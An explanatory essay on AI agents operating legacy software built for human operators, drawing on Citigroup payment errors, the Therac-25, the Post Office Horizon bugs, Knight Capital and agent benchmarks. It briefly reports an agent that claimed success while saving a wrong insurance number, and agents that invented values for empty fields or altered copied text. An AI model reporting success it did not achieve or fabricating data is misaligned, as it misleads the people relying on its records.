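# AI agents operating legacy systems built for human operators

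## Legacy software, its operators and the agents that now use it

A legacy system is old software or equipment that an organisation still depends on and finds hard to replace or change. Banks hold accounts on such systems, tax offices assess returns with them and hospitals bill patients through them. Many date from a time when a trained operator sat at the screen all day. Their designers relied on the operator to notice when something looked wrong, and left many checks out of the software. AI agents now do some of the operators' work. An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions in software. It reads a screen or a record, chooses a step, takes it and reads the result. The main safety question is whether anyone still does the operator's checking once agents take over.

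The UK government's *Updated Definition of Legacy IT* (2026) identifies legacy systems by their burden and risk, not by age alone. A system qualifies if it meets any one of seven conditions: its maker no longer supports it, its contracts have lapsed, too few people understand it, it no longer meets the organisation's needs, its hardware is failing, its security falls below the minimum, or it relies on another legacy system. The third condition is the most relevant to agents, because an organisation that has lost the people who knew a system has a strong reason to give the work to an agent, but few staff left who can tell whether the agent does it properly.

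Legacy systems are slow to replace, even where everyone wants them replaced. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025), a review by the US Congress's audit office, listed the eleven federal systems most in need of modernisation. They were 23 to 60 years old, and eight used outdated programming languages. Of ten systems that GAO had singled out in 2019, agencies had finished modernising three by February 2025. A new core system can take a bank five years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Hands Banks a Shortcut Around Billion-Dollar Core Rewrites* (2026). Owners also don't always know what they would be replacing. Amazon Science's *How agentic AI helps heal the systems we can’t replace* (2026) describes a typical system in which a 1990s database sits on top of a mainframe, a portal on top of the database and a web page on top of everything. It also describes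 replacement projects that stall because of connections nobody knew about.

AI may make rewriting cheaper. PYMNTS's *2 Engineers, Unlimited Tokens and Cisco’s 98% Rewrite* (2026) reports that Cisco is trying to use AI to replace nearly all of its legacy code within two years. But much of an agent's appeal is that it can operate the old system without a rewrite.

### The main kinds of system

A mainframe is a large central computer built to process huge numbers of transactions without stopping. Most run IBM's z/OS operating system. IBM counts 44 of the world's 50 largest banks as mainframe users, a figure that the Agentic AI Foundation's *What agents look like when the data can't leave the building* repeats. Much of a mainframe's work is batch jobs, programs that process many records unattended, often at night, to post the day's payments or calculate interest. Staff submit each job with a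 short script that names the files and steps, and find out afterwards whether it finished.

An enterprise resource planning (ERP) system keeps a company's accounts, purchasing, stock and payroll in one database, so an entry by one department changes the figures another department works from.

Factories and utilities use operational technology, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. A programmable logic controller is a small, rugged computer that reads sensors many times a second and switches motors or valves in response. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects readings from many controllers, shows them in a control room and sends the operators' commands back. An agent's mistake in these systems can start a pump or open a breaker.

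### What operators know

Operators know how a system actually behaves, which can differ from what its manual describes. Amazon Science reports that staff at large institutions know which warnings they can ignore, which fields they must fill in twice and which screens they must never refresh. These quirks usually have a reason, though few people remember it. A field may need entering twice because one copy feeds the screen and the other feeds a batch job. A form may empty itself because a background job restarted halfway through. Operators also learn to spot a frozen screen, where the values look plausible but are out of date. They notice that the clock in the corner has stopped, or that a pressure reading that always flickers has held still for a minute.

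Amazon develops agents for this kind of work and has an interest in stressing how odd the old systems are. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, from agents that kept notes while working through hundreds of tasks on three enterprise platforms. The agents wrote 38 files. Most of each file covered pitfalls and which label belonged to which field, while the procedure itself was typically a single call to the platform. One note concerned a setting in ERPNext, an ERP system, whose name suggests that an invoice requires a sales order, although switching it on allows invoices without one. Agents can evidently learn some of the operator's knowledge by trial and error, but these agents were able to make their errors on a test copy.

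### The design envelope and what lies past its edge

Every system has a design envelope, the range of inputs, states, speeds and loads in which its makers built it to work correctly. The exercised range is the part of that envelope that ordinary use has reached. Suppose an order screen allows 999 lines per order, and in thirty years no clerk has entered more than 40. An order of 1,000 lines is outside the design envelope, while one of 500 lines is inside it but outside the exercised range. A fault at line 256 could have gone unnoticed since the first day. Thirty years without trouble is good evidence that orders of up to 40 lines work, but poor evidence about longer ones. An agent whose habits differ from a clerk's can therefore leave the exercised range without breaking any written rule.

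David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University who studies how complex systems fail, defines brittleness in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2018) as a rapid fall or collapse in performance when events push a system beyond its boundaries. He attributes the suddenness to saturation. A system has a finite capacity to respond, and each disturbance uses some of it up. The work can look normal from outside until that capacity is gone and the system can't respond to the next disturbance. For example, if a nightly batch job has a six-hour window, nobody notices when it takes five hours and fifty minutes, but when it takes six hours and ten minutes, the accounts are still locked when the branches open.

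Woods adds that the boundary moves and that the people responsible for a system tend to be overconfident about where it lies, partly because staff quietly fill the gaps. "In general, systems as designed and operated are more brittle than stakeholders realize," Woods writes. If that is right, an owner who judges a system by its record is also judging its operators, and the record may not carry over when an agent replaces them.

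The cases behind this theory come from emergency rooms, intensive care and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, so applying it to old office software is an argument by analogy. But the mechanism requires only finite capacity and changing demand, and legacy systems have both. In a later lecture, *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, Woods recalls warning about brittle autonomous systems since 1987 and being told each time that the next advance in AI would fix the problem. A better model may well make the agent less brittle, but it would not change the six-hour window.

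### How an agent reaches the system

Many legacy programs offer few or no programming interfaces, so an agent can only operate them through the screen. It receives a screenshot and responds with mouse movements and keystrokes. This lets it work with almost any program and see what a clerk would see, including warnings and greyed-out buttons. But the screenshot is already slightly out of date by the time the agent clicks. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, note that windows change on their own and that permission prompts can appear after the agent has formed its plan, so even a short delay can make a correct action wrong.

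An agent working from the screen also cannot see the stored record. *LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 28 tasks in Windows programs, many of them old-fashioned ones like those used in clinics and back offices. One agent added a new patient to a dental practice's records, reported success and returned plausible details, but the database held 4212505 as the insurance number instead of 1234567890. The models date from early 2026 or before, so their error rates are a poor guide to today's agents, but what a program displays can differ from what it has saved whichever agent is using it.

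Mainframes and IBM's smaller business computers also have a text terminal, the "green screen", which is a grid of characters with fields to fill in. Glama's *ibmi-mcp*, an entry in a directory of agent tools, lists what one terminal connection gives an agent: the visible text, the cursor position, data about the input fields, and the function keys. The agent receives exact characters, so it cannot misread a blurred digit as it might in a screenshot. On a mainframe terminal, as Hypercubic's *The terminal* explains, nothing the user types reaches the mainframe until they press Enter or a function key. The agent learns the result only from the next screen, whose brief text a programmer wrote decades ago for colleagues who already knew what it left out.

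A programming interface (API) lets one program call another without going through a screen. An agent using an API receives stored values and error codes directly but cannot see anything that exists only on the screen. In tests by Bechard and colleagues at the enterprise software company ServiceNow, agents had to use a feature that lets an administrator act as another user. The API returned the web's standard success code, but nothing happened because the feature depends on browser cookies. An agent with a browser switched users in two clicks. Figures on a dashboard could also differ from the same figures recomputed from the tables because of rounding or the chart's display rules. Chen and colleagues point out that each mistake made through an API is more consequential because a single call can do the work of many clicks.

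Neither route is better on every task. Of 330 ServiceNow tasks, the agent that wrote its own API calls solved 55 that the browser agent did not, while the browser agent solved 51 that the API agent did not. Some of this difference is probably chance variation between runs, but the impersonation tasks show that not all of it is.

The remaining route is an adapter, software between the agent and the legacy system that allows only defined, checked operations. Many adapters now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for offering tools to agents. The agent sees a list of operations and gets tidy replies, but it can't see anything the adapter's author left out. When Bechard and colleagues asked an agent to order an iPad using a ready-made set of 83 ServiceNow tools, it found the item in the catalogue but had no tool for ordering it, so it filed a support ticket instead and failed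 the task. Success rates with that set were 11.5% to 18.5%, compared with 62% or more for the other two routes. Nobody had tailored the tools to the tasks, and a set of seven general operations did far better on ERPNext, so the result is stronger evidence against narrow tool sets than against adapters in general.

An adapter can also hide the age of its data. Because mainframe records are hard to access, many systems work from a copy that is extracted periodically. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that an agent reading an hour-old copy during an incident gives a plausible but wrong answer.

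### Agents in use on mainframes and enterprise software

At first, AI products for mainframe staff mostly gave advice. IBM launched watsonx Assistant for Z in 2024 as a chat assistant that could also start automation the customer already trusted. Ramakrishnan's *IBM watsonx Assistant for Z* describes a newer version with agents that carry out whole workflows under minimal supervision. Among its programming tools, IBM similarly presents watsonx Code Assistant for Z as help with individual coding tasks, and Bob, its newer assistant, as a tool that completes full workflows on the mainframe.

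*What's New in RSEAPI 1.2.5* (McKnight, 2026) shows Bob submitting a job from a plain-language request, following its progress and fetching the output. Through the same connection, an agent can manage the mainframe's files and run UNIX commands, on several machines in one conversation. A licensed customer turns this on with one setting and a restart. A separate product, z/OS Connect, turns a company's existing API operations into tools that agents can call, according to IBM (2025).

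Agent connections are at an earlier stage in Zowe, an open-source set of tools for working with mainframes from ordinary computers. *Using Zowe in an AI world with MCP AI Agents*, by Toews and Winchester, sorts commands into safe (reading), cautious (submitting a job) and blocked (DELETE, CANCEL and PURGE). However, a submitted job can itself contain a step that deletes files, and blocking the DELETE command prevents this only if the server also inspects the job. The Open Mainframe Project reports that in an April 2026 demonstration of a Zowe server, submitting a job required a person's confirmation. One use shown was handling overnight job failures, where the agent would explain what went wrong and "suggest or execute fixes". This reduces the operator's role from working out a repair to approving one.

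Agents that take actions in enterprise software mostly do so through the screen. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra as a model that works across websites, desktop programs and internal tools without APIs. PYMNTS reported in September 2026 that the model finished a screen task in about half the time its predecessor took, but that the best AI still completed fewer than a third of long, realistic jobs. Vendors say much more about what these products can do than about how many customers let them change live records.

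### One odd screen

In a hypothetical case, a clerk, a script and an agent all use the same terminal program to post refunds for an insurer. After each refund, the program normally displays REQUEST ACCEPTED, 1 ITEM POSTED, but on the last working day of the month it displays REQUEST ACCEPTED, 0 ITEMS POSTED.

A clerk with twenty years in the department knows that the month-end job has started early and locked the ledger, and that the refund is waiting in a queue and will post overnight. The clerk writes the policy number on a pad, enters nothing more and checks in the morning.

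A fixed script checks for the word ACCEPTED, finds it and moves on to the next customer. The refund posts overnight, but the script would have moved on even if the refund had been lost.

The agent reads the whole line and stops at the zero. It checks the ledger, finds no refund and enters the refund again. The same message comes back, so the agent reports that the refund has failed and asks for help. The queue clears overnight, and the customer receives the money twice.

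## Screens that rely on someone noticing a mistake

The refund screen in that example was safe as long as the person reading it knew what the zero meant. Many data-entry screens in legacy systems depend on their users in the same way. A field may open with a value already in it, which the user has to notice and delete. A label may misrepresent what its field does. A warning may disappear with one click. Organisations often add a second approver for large sums, but that person usually looks at the same screen and knows a colleague has already checked it.

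These arrangements failed in four well-documented cases at Citigroup, one of the largest US banks. People made all four mistakes, and each case shows what an agent would face at the same screen.

### Amount fields that accept any number

In mid-March 2024, a sanctions check at Citigroup stopped four payments, totalling $280, on their way to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280*, a Financial Times report carried by the Irish Times, describes how the bank soon cleared the payments but they remained stuck in its system. The technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a backup screen that staff rarely used. The amount field on that screen came prefilled with 15 zeros, which the user had to delete. The employee didn't delete them, and a second official assigned to check the transaction before processing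 also missed the mistake. When the payment posted in April, the bank credited the customer's account with $81 trillion.

About 90 minutes later a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances, and Citigroup reversed the entry within several hours. No money left the bank. Citigroup said a payment of that size could never have gone out, according to *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025). This is plausible because the sum was larger than everything the bank owns, but smaller mistakes could be harder to catch. Four stray zeros would have turned $280 into $2.8 million, an unremarkable payment at a bank of this size.

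The system was designed to support the backup screen, but people rarely used it. Someone who used it every week would have learned to clear the field first. An agent could easily end up there the way the employee did, after the normal route failed and a colleague suggested another.

In the same month, an employee in Citigroup's wealth-management business pasted a customer's account number into the field for the dollar amount. The bank nearly moved about $6 billion, more than a thousand times the intended sum, and staff found the mistake on the next business day (Gillespie, 2025, *Citi's wealth unit reports $6B near miss*). An account number consists of digits, so the form would accept it as an amount unless someone had also set a sensible upper limit.

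Citigroup later introduced a companywide tool to vet large, unusual payments and fully automated the process behind the $81 trillion error. But the program that now fills in the form still has to put each number in the right field.

Citigroup had thirteen near misses of $1 billion or more in 2023 and ten in 2024, according to an internal report seen by the Financial Times. Former regulators and bank risk managers told the newspaper that near misses of that size were unusual in the industry. Banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, however, so it is hard to say how often other banks make such mistakes.

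### A label that three people misread

Both 2024 errors moved money between accounts inside the bank, but an earlier one sent money out of it. In August 2020 Citibank, the group's main banking business, was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to pay the lenders $7.8 million in interest. It sent them about $900 million, most of it the bank's own money.

Judge Jesse Furman's February 2021 opinion in the resulting lawsuit explains how the software, Flexcube, contributed. To make the intended payment, staff had to enter it as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then divert the principal to an internal account. The employee entered that account in the field labeled PRINCIPAL. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan* describes the resulting screen as plainly showing that the user had directed the principal to an internal ledger account.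 But Flexcube required the same account in two more fields, FRONT and FUND. Without those entries, it paid the principal to the lenders.

Citibank required three people to agree to a payment of this kind. One contractor entered it, a second checked it and a Citibank manager gave the final approval. They all believed that filling in PRINCIPAL was enough, although the bank's written instructions listed all three fields. Because they shared this belief, the approvals added very little.

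Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but the warning gave no amount, and the interest was supposed to leave the bank. The same message would have appeared if the staff had filled in the form correctly, so it could not help them tell whether they had made a mistake.

Staff found the mistake the next day. Some lenders returned a total of about $385 million, but others refused to return their share, which totaled more than $500 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022). Furman ruled that they could keep it. An appeals court overturned the ruling in September 2022, and Citibank recovered the money more than two years after sending it.

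### 711 warnings in one box

On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares in one basket, a group of orders that go to market together. A spreadsheet tool for building baskets was down that morning, so the trader worked directly in the order system. Its screen let the trader enter the basket's size either in dollars, under "Notional", or in units of a share index, under "Quantity". The trader typed 58 million into Quantity. One unit was worth about $7,684, which made the basket worth $444 billion.

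The trader checked the entry but missed the error, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the UK market regulator's account of the case. The trader looked at a field showing the quantity multiplied by the index price. An outside data feed normally supplied the price, but it was unavailable, so the software used -1 and the field displayed -58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on, although other fields on the same screen displayed the correct total.

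A box then opened with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's banking supervisor, counted 65 hard blocks among them in its *Final Notice* (2024). Hard blocks stop an order whatever the trader does. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader can override. The warning that should have caught the error compared the value of the whole basket with a $100 million limit. It was at the bottom of the list and gave no value because the market data needed to calculate one was missing. The loss of that data had also spoiled the field the trader relied on.

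The box let the trader either override all the soft warnings or cancel everything. The trader overrode them without scrolling down. The hard blocks removed $248 billion of orders. A final confirmation box showed the value of the rest, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

Over the next 14 minutes the firm sold $1.4 billion of shares. Several European indices dropped, one of them by just over 4% within five minutes, and the firm lost $48 million. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave. The team covering for it was busy answering clients' questions about the falling market and did not at first connect the fall with Citigroup's orders. A separate monitoring system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The trader eventually found the error after opening a risk screen to check a colleague's booking. The screen showed a negative position of $800 million,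 growing quickly, where the trader expected a positive one of about $1.1 billion.

The trader clicked through the warning, as traders using this system often did. In November 2020, someone on the same desk had closed a similar box that contained a warning about a real fault. That person explained that traders saw the box often because of problems with market data and price limits. A few months earlier, the firm's internal auditors had reported that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides were appropriate. People learn to dismiss a warning that appears mostly when nothing is wrong, and the firm had no way of noticing that its traders had learned to do this.

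Both regulators conclude that a hard block on the value of the whole basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. The London desk got one, set at $4 billion, eleven days after the error. That limit would stop a $444 billion mistake but not a $3 billion one, because it is almost 70 times the value of the basket the trader intended to sell. A hard limit must allow the largest legitimate order, so the firm still depends on someone noticing mistakes that fall below it.

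### Whether an agent would do better

An agent doesn't get tired or bored, so it can read the 711th warning as carefully as the first. It can also compare the amount on the screen with the amount in its instructions. That comparison would have caught both of the 2024 errors, as long as the agent looked at the field after filling it in and before submitting the form. The check is simple enough for a short conventional program, and its benefit comes from being done on every payment.

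The May 2022 screen is harder for an agent. If it looked only at the field the trader used, it would have found the expected number with a minus sign in front. To notice the problem there, it would have had to ask why the value was negative, or why 58 million units of an index were worth 58 million dollars. It would have had further chances to stop, including at the final box, which displayed $196 billion. A careful agent would probably have caught the mistake, but only if it tried to explain each figure instead of just checking it off.

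Comparing the entry with the instructions would not have been enough to catch the mistake in the Revlon payment, because the staff wanted the principal to go to an internal account and the screen appeared to confirm that it would. The agent would also have needed to know about the FRONT and FUND fields. If it had been given the bank's written instructions, it might well have done better than the three people, who shared a misunderstanding. Otherwise it would probably have read PRINCIPAL as they did, because the ordinary meaning of the word suggested the wrong procedure.

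An agent could also act as the second approver. If it runs on the same model as the first agent and reads the same screen, it is likely to misread the same label. It would be more useful if it had the original request and a separate record to compare with the result. The person who caught the $81 trillion credit was looking at account balances, and the trader found the May 2022 error on a separate risk system. A person who approves an agent's entries needs a separate record just as much.

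### Agents on enterprise screens

These are arguments about what an agent could do. In *UI-CUBE*, Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues (2025) tested agents on imitations of enterprise software. The researchers work for UiPath, which sells automation software and entered its own agent in the test. Of the 226 tasks they built, 136 are simple and involve a single kind of control, such as a date picker, a form or a sortable table. Of the 90 complex tasks, 50 involve copying data or applying a rule to many records, and 40 reproduce work in business products such as SAP's stock system and Workday's personnel system. A program checked the final state of the application, so an agent could not pass just by reporting success.

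The test covered five agents from 2025, each at three screen resolutions. People who had never used the applications attempted the same tasks.

| Who attempted the tasks | Complex tasks completed | Simple tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| People new to the software | 61.2% | 97.9% |
| UiPath agent with GPT-5 | 19.4% | 84.8% |
| UiPath agent with GPT-5 mini | 18.4% | 77.0% |
| UiPath agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.9% | 68.6% |
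| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 10.5% | 70.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 4.0 | 9.5% | 66.7% |

Cristescu and colleagues call the drop on complex tasks a "capability cliff" and attribute it to fundamental limits in the agents' memory and planning. But the greater number of steps explains a good part of the drop. People needed 5.6 steps on average for a simple task and 41.4 for a complex one. An agent that got each step right 97.1% of the time, independently of the others, would finish 85% of the simple tasks, which matches the best agent's score, but only about 30% of the complex ones. The best agent finished 19%, so accumulated small errors probably weren't the only cause, but they leave only about 11 percentage points of the 66-point drop unexplained.

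A limit on steps may account for some of that gap. UiPath reports on its page about the benchmark that each agent had at most 50 steps, while people averaged more than 70 on the copying and business-process tasks. The scores on that page differ slightly from the paper's, so the two may describe different runs. If the limit applied to both, some agents ran out of steps on tasks they might have completed.

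The human participants were new to the software, so their scores are a poor guide to how an operator with twenty years in the department would perform. Some of their failures also came from having to type answers by hand in JSON, a data format in which a misplaced comma makes the answer invalid.

Claude completed 89% of simple tasks at the lowest screen resolution and 37.5% at 4K, where it more often clicked in the wrong place. Owners can avoid much of that problem by giving the agent a low-resolution screen.

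The error analysis is more relevant to the Citigroup cases than the scores are, although it gives examples without counting how often each error occurred. When a source left a field empty, agents sometimes invented a plausible value. When copying text, they sometimes "corrected" or reformatted it in ways that changed its meaning. An agent that can catch a stray zero can still introduce errors like these, which a tired clerk rarely makes. An operator can spot an absurd amount, but a made-up phone number or a reformatted part number looks like good data and would also pass a later format check.

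Agents also got stuck when the usual route through a program was unavailable and the screen did something unexpected. To recover, they had to experiment, with no reliable way to do so without risking an action they could not undo. One agent repeated the same failed action over and over. The employee with the stuck $280 payment was in much the same position, facing an unfamiliar screen without the normal route. UI-CUBE contains few such situations. Error states make up 2.7% of the interface structures in its tasks, and forms or pages with values already filled in make up 2.3%.

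Agents have improved a lot since then, so the scores in the table are out of date. According to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Fable 5 scored 86% on OSWorld-Verified, a widely used test of everyday computer tasks, and the leading agent scored 90.2%. People completed about 72% of the tasks in the original OSWorld. *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes that developers of several models now report scores above the human level.

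Longer tasks remain harder. In *MyPCBench* (2026), a set of 184 personal-assistant tasks, the best of six models, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 55.4% perfectly. On tasks involving seven or more applications, three of the models never achieved a perfect result.

Of the newer studies, *OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to clerical data entry. It tested agents on repetitive jobs such as entering a stack of receipts into an expense report. Most jobs took between 50 and 200 steps. On the business tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 83% on one of the benchmark's two measures and 61% on the other, compared with 93% and 83% for people. A UiPath agent with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 48% and 30%, although UiPath (2026) had announced in January that its agent with the same model ranked first on OSWorld-Verified. A high rank on a general test is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will handle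 long data-entry jobs.

Wu and colleagues found that early mistakes affected later entries. A receipt in the wrong field could displace the next one, and any wrong amount made the final total wrong. They also tried giving each receipt to a separate agent, but this did not solve the problem because each agent started from the form as the previous one had left it.

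## Speed, repetition and forgotten code

In the Citigroup cases, someone entered the wrong thing. Software can also fail when every entry is correct, because an entry comes too quickly, arrives twice or triggers a function nobody has used for years. People type slowly, usually enter things once and keep to the few screens their job requires. These habits keep a system within the range of use it has already handled, so a fault outside that range can stay hidden for as long as the habits last.

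### Editing faster than the machine could follow

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine used in US and Canadian hospitals, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files.

The Therac-25 treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times as strong at a target, and the resulting X-rays passed through a filter. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it could hit the patient at nearly full strength. The previous model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. For the Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL),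 relied mostly on software.

Operators typed each prescription at a terminal outside the treatment room. They complained that this took too long, so AECL let them copy existing values by pressing Return. After that, a practised operator could get through the form in seconds.

On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays out of habit when the prescription called for electrons. The operator moved the cursor up, changed the "x" to an "e", pressed Return until the cursor reached the bottom of the form, and saw the message "beam ready". The correction took less time than the machine needed to set the magnets that bend its beam, which was about eight seconds.

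Leveson and Turner explain what the software did in that time. When the cursor first reached the bottom of the form, the program looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began setting the magnets. It was supposed to keep checking for edits while it waited, and to start again if it found one. But the wait was divided into several shorter ones, and the program stopped checking after the first, so it missed any later edit. Another part of the program, which positioned the turntable, picked up the change. The screen and the turntable were therefore set for electrons, while the beam still had its X-ray settings. Programmers call this a race condition, an error that depends on the order in which events happen. The software appears to have had no check that the beam and turntable settings matched.

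The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The screen showed that the patient had received 6 units of radiation out of 202. Stoppages were common and had always been harmless, so the operator pressed P, for "proceed". The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the second dose came. The operator could not see or hear this because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads but received 16,500 to 25,000, according to later simulations, and died five months later.

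AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce the malfunction. One of them reportedly said that an overdose was impossible. The centre began using the machine again on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same quick correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked through the steps with the operator, who remembered them exactly. They eventually reproduced Malfunction 54 and found that it depended on how fast they edited the form. Hager had to practise before he could type quickly enough to produce it at will. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that speed mattered. The centre had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first accident, but those treatments gave little evidence about corrections made at this speed.

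Beginners could set off the same fault. The Therac-20 shared some of the Therac-25's code, and one at the University of Chicago blew fuses whenever a new class of students started using it. The fuses could blow three times a week and then not at all for months. Frank Borger, the centre's physicist, heard what had happened in Tyler and traced the blown fuses to the students' "creative methods of editing", which triggered the same bug. Leveson and Turner report that no patient was in danger because the Therac-20's hardware kept the beam off.

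In their study of the Therac-25 accidents, Leveson and Turner warn against focusing on the particular bug, because almost any complex program will do something unexpected under some conditions. They mainly blame poor software engineering and the decision to build a machine that depended on its software for safety. They add that coding errors like these were an unusual cause of computer-related accidents, most of which came from requirements that left something out or mishandled some state of the system. Searching old code only for race conditions would therefore miss much of the danger.

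### The same entry, more than once

A second fault in the Therac-25 involved a counter. While the operator prepared a treatment, the program ran one routine several hundred times and added one to the counter on each pass. The program checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. According to Leveson and Turner, an operator in Yakima, Washington, pressed the "set" button at exactly that moment in January 1987, and the full beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position. Any single press was unlikely to coincide with the zero, but repeated presses made it more likely that one eventually would.

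People also repeat an action when the first attempt seems to have failed. At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the Therac-25 shut down after five seconds and displayed "no dose", which gave the operator good reason to try again. The operator pressed P four times, with the same result each time. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. Investigators never established the cause with certainty.

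Post office clerks in the UK had the same problem with money. Their branches have used an accounting system called Horizon, run by Fujitsu, since late 1999. A group led by Alan Bates, a former branch manager, sued the Post Office, and the High Court examined Horizon's faults. *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) sets out the judge's technical findings.

In October 2015, the manager of the Dalmellington branch sent £8,000 in cash to an outreach branch, a part-time counter of the kind run from a van or village hall. Horizon recorded the delivery four times. The outreach branch's accounts then showed £32,000 received, which left it £24,000 short.

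Horizon had earlier logged a user out before the login was complete, which left an unfinished task in its memory. After the manager accepted the cash and the receipt printed, the program found this task and treated the delivery as incomplete. It displayed the same screen again with the Enter key still active, and each press recorded another £8,000.

The screen looked like an ordinary screen waiting for confirmation and had not frozen. A Fujitsu specialist wrote that a user in that position was "likely to press Enter again". In its own account, the branch did not mention extra key presses, only one receipt after another until the manager was able to stop it at four.

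Fujitsu then searched its records and found 112 possible cases since 2010, 65 of them in the first year. The Post Office or the branches had corrected 108 at the time, and on the evidence before the court no manager had to pay for a shortfall that this bug caused. But neither company knew until late 2015 that the software was at fault. The Post Office argued in court that an outsider could not tell a clerk's double entry from one caused by the screen. Fraser thought this helped the claimants, because the bug left no visible sign and its effects could pass for human error. In any old system, a list of clerks' mistakes may likewise include some that the software made.

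Fujitsu had a fix for the code within days but could not fit it into the next release. Wicks (2015), in *Email from Tony Wicks to Sandie Bothick*, proposed waiting for a later one, because branch managers could avoid the problem if advised "not to press enter multiple times". The fix reached branches in January 2016.

A case from July 2017 is closer to what an agent is likely to meet. A branch sold a £100 mobile phone top-up, and the transaction timed out on the screen. It appeared not to have completed, so the branch tried again, although Horizon had recorded the first attempt as successful. *Drop and Go Bug* (2025), a legal briefing published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, traces the fault to a script maintained by Atos, another supplier. The fault is one of 29 entries in Fraser's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019).

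Horizon could also record one delivery twice when two counters handled it at the same time. In August 2010, two counters in one branch looked up the same pouch of cash at 09:05 and 09:06, and both recorded its arrival at 09:08. Before recording a pouch, Horizon queried the database to check whether another counter had already done so. But the query used the wrong name for the pouch's number, so it always came back empty and the check passed. Clerks almost never processed one pouch at two counters at once, and Fujitsu recorded the problem as "very rare". The branch could not undo the second entry because Horizon did not allow reversals of deliveries.

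### A function nobody had used since 2003

The duplicates at Dalmellington stopped at four, but on the morning of 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, repeated itself millions of times. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the US market regulator's findings against the firm, describes how this happened.

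Knight's automated router took each customer's order, called a "parent", and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until the parent was full. One of the router's old functions, Power Peg, included a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders at that point. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in the router. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter earlier in the router's code. The move left Power Peg unable to stop sending child orders once the parent was full, but Knight did not retest it.

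This made no difference for seven years. Then the New York Stock Exchange announced a new programme for retail orders, to start on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote code to take part. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no setting that had switched on the old function and would now switch on the new one. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, so the flag still started Power Peg on the eighth. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the technician's work.

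The first signs came at about 8:01 that morning, when a few early orders reached the router. Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Once the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth sent child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but the router never received that information.

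Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into 4 million completed trades in about 45 minutes. That is roughly 1,500 trades a second and nearly 19,000 for each order. A person making one trade a second would have needed 46 days without a break to make that many. Knight lost more than $460 million, or over $10 million a minute.

Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened. Their monitoring tool, PMON, displayed completed trades, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. It raised no alarms and did not show limits, so the person watching had to know them. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop an order. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If they had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million within the first second, too quickly for anyone to react.

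While orders were still going out, the technology team tried to find the fault. It removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. The flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too, and the losses grew.

### What hindsight adds to these accounts

In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, a long commentary on the SEC's order, the engineer John Allspaw objects to lists of what Knight should have done. He argues that the order compares the firm's conduct with the rules, which is a regulator's job, but does not explain why people acted as they did. Saying that they failed to do something only describes what never happened. To learn from an accident, an investigator has to find out why each step made sense to the person who took it.

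Several details of the Knight story look different from that point of view. Engineers everywhere receive automatic messages that they have learned to treat as noise, and after any outage someone can find warnings that were missed, so the 97 unread emails are less damning than they sound. Going back to the last version that worked is an ordinary response to a bad release. The technician presumably believed that all eight servers had the new code, and the order does not explain why. Allspaw also asks whether readers would judge Knight's precautions as harshly if the firm had lost $1,000.

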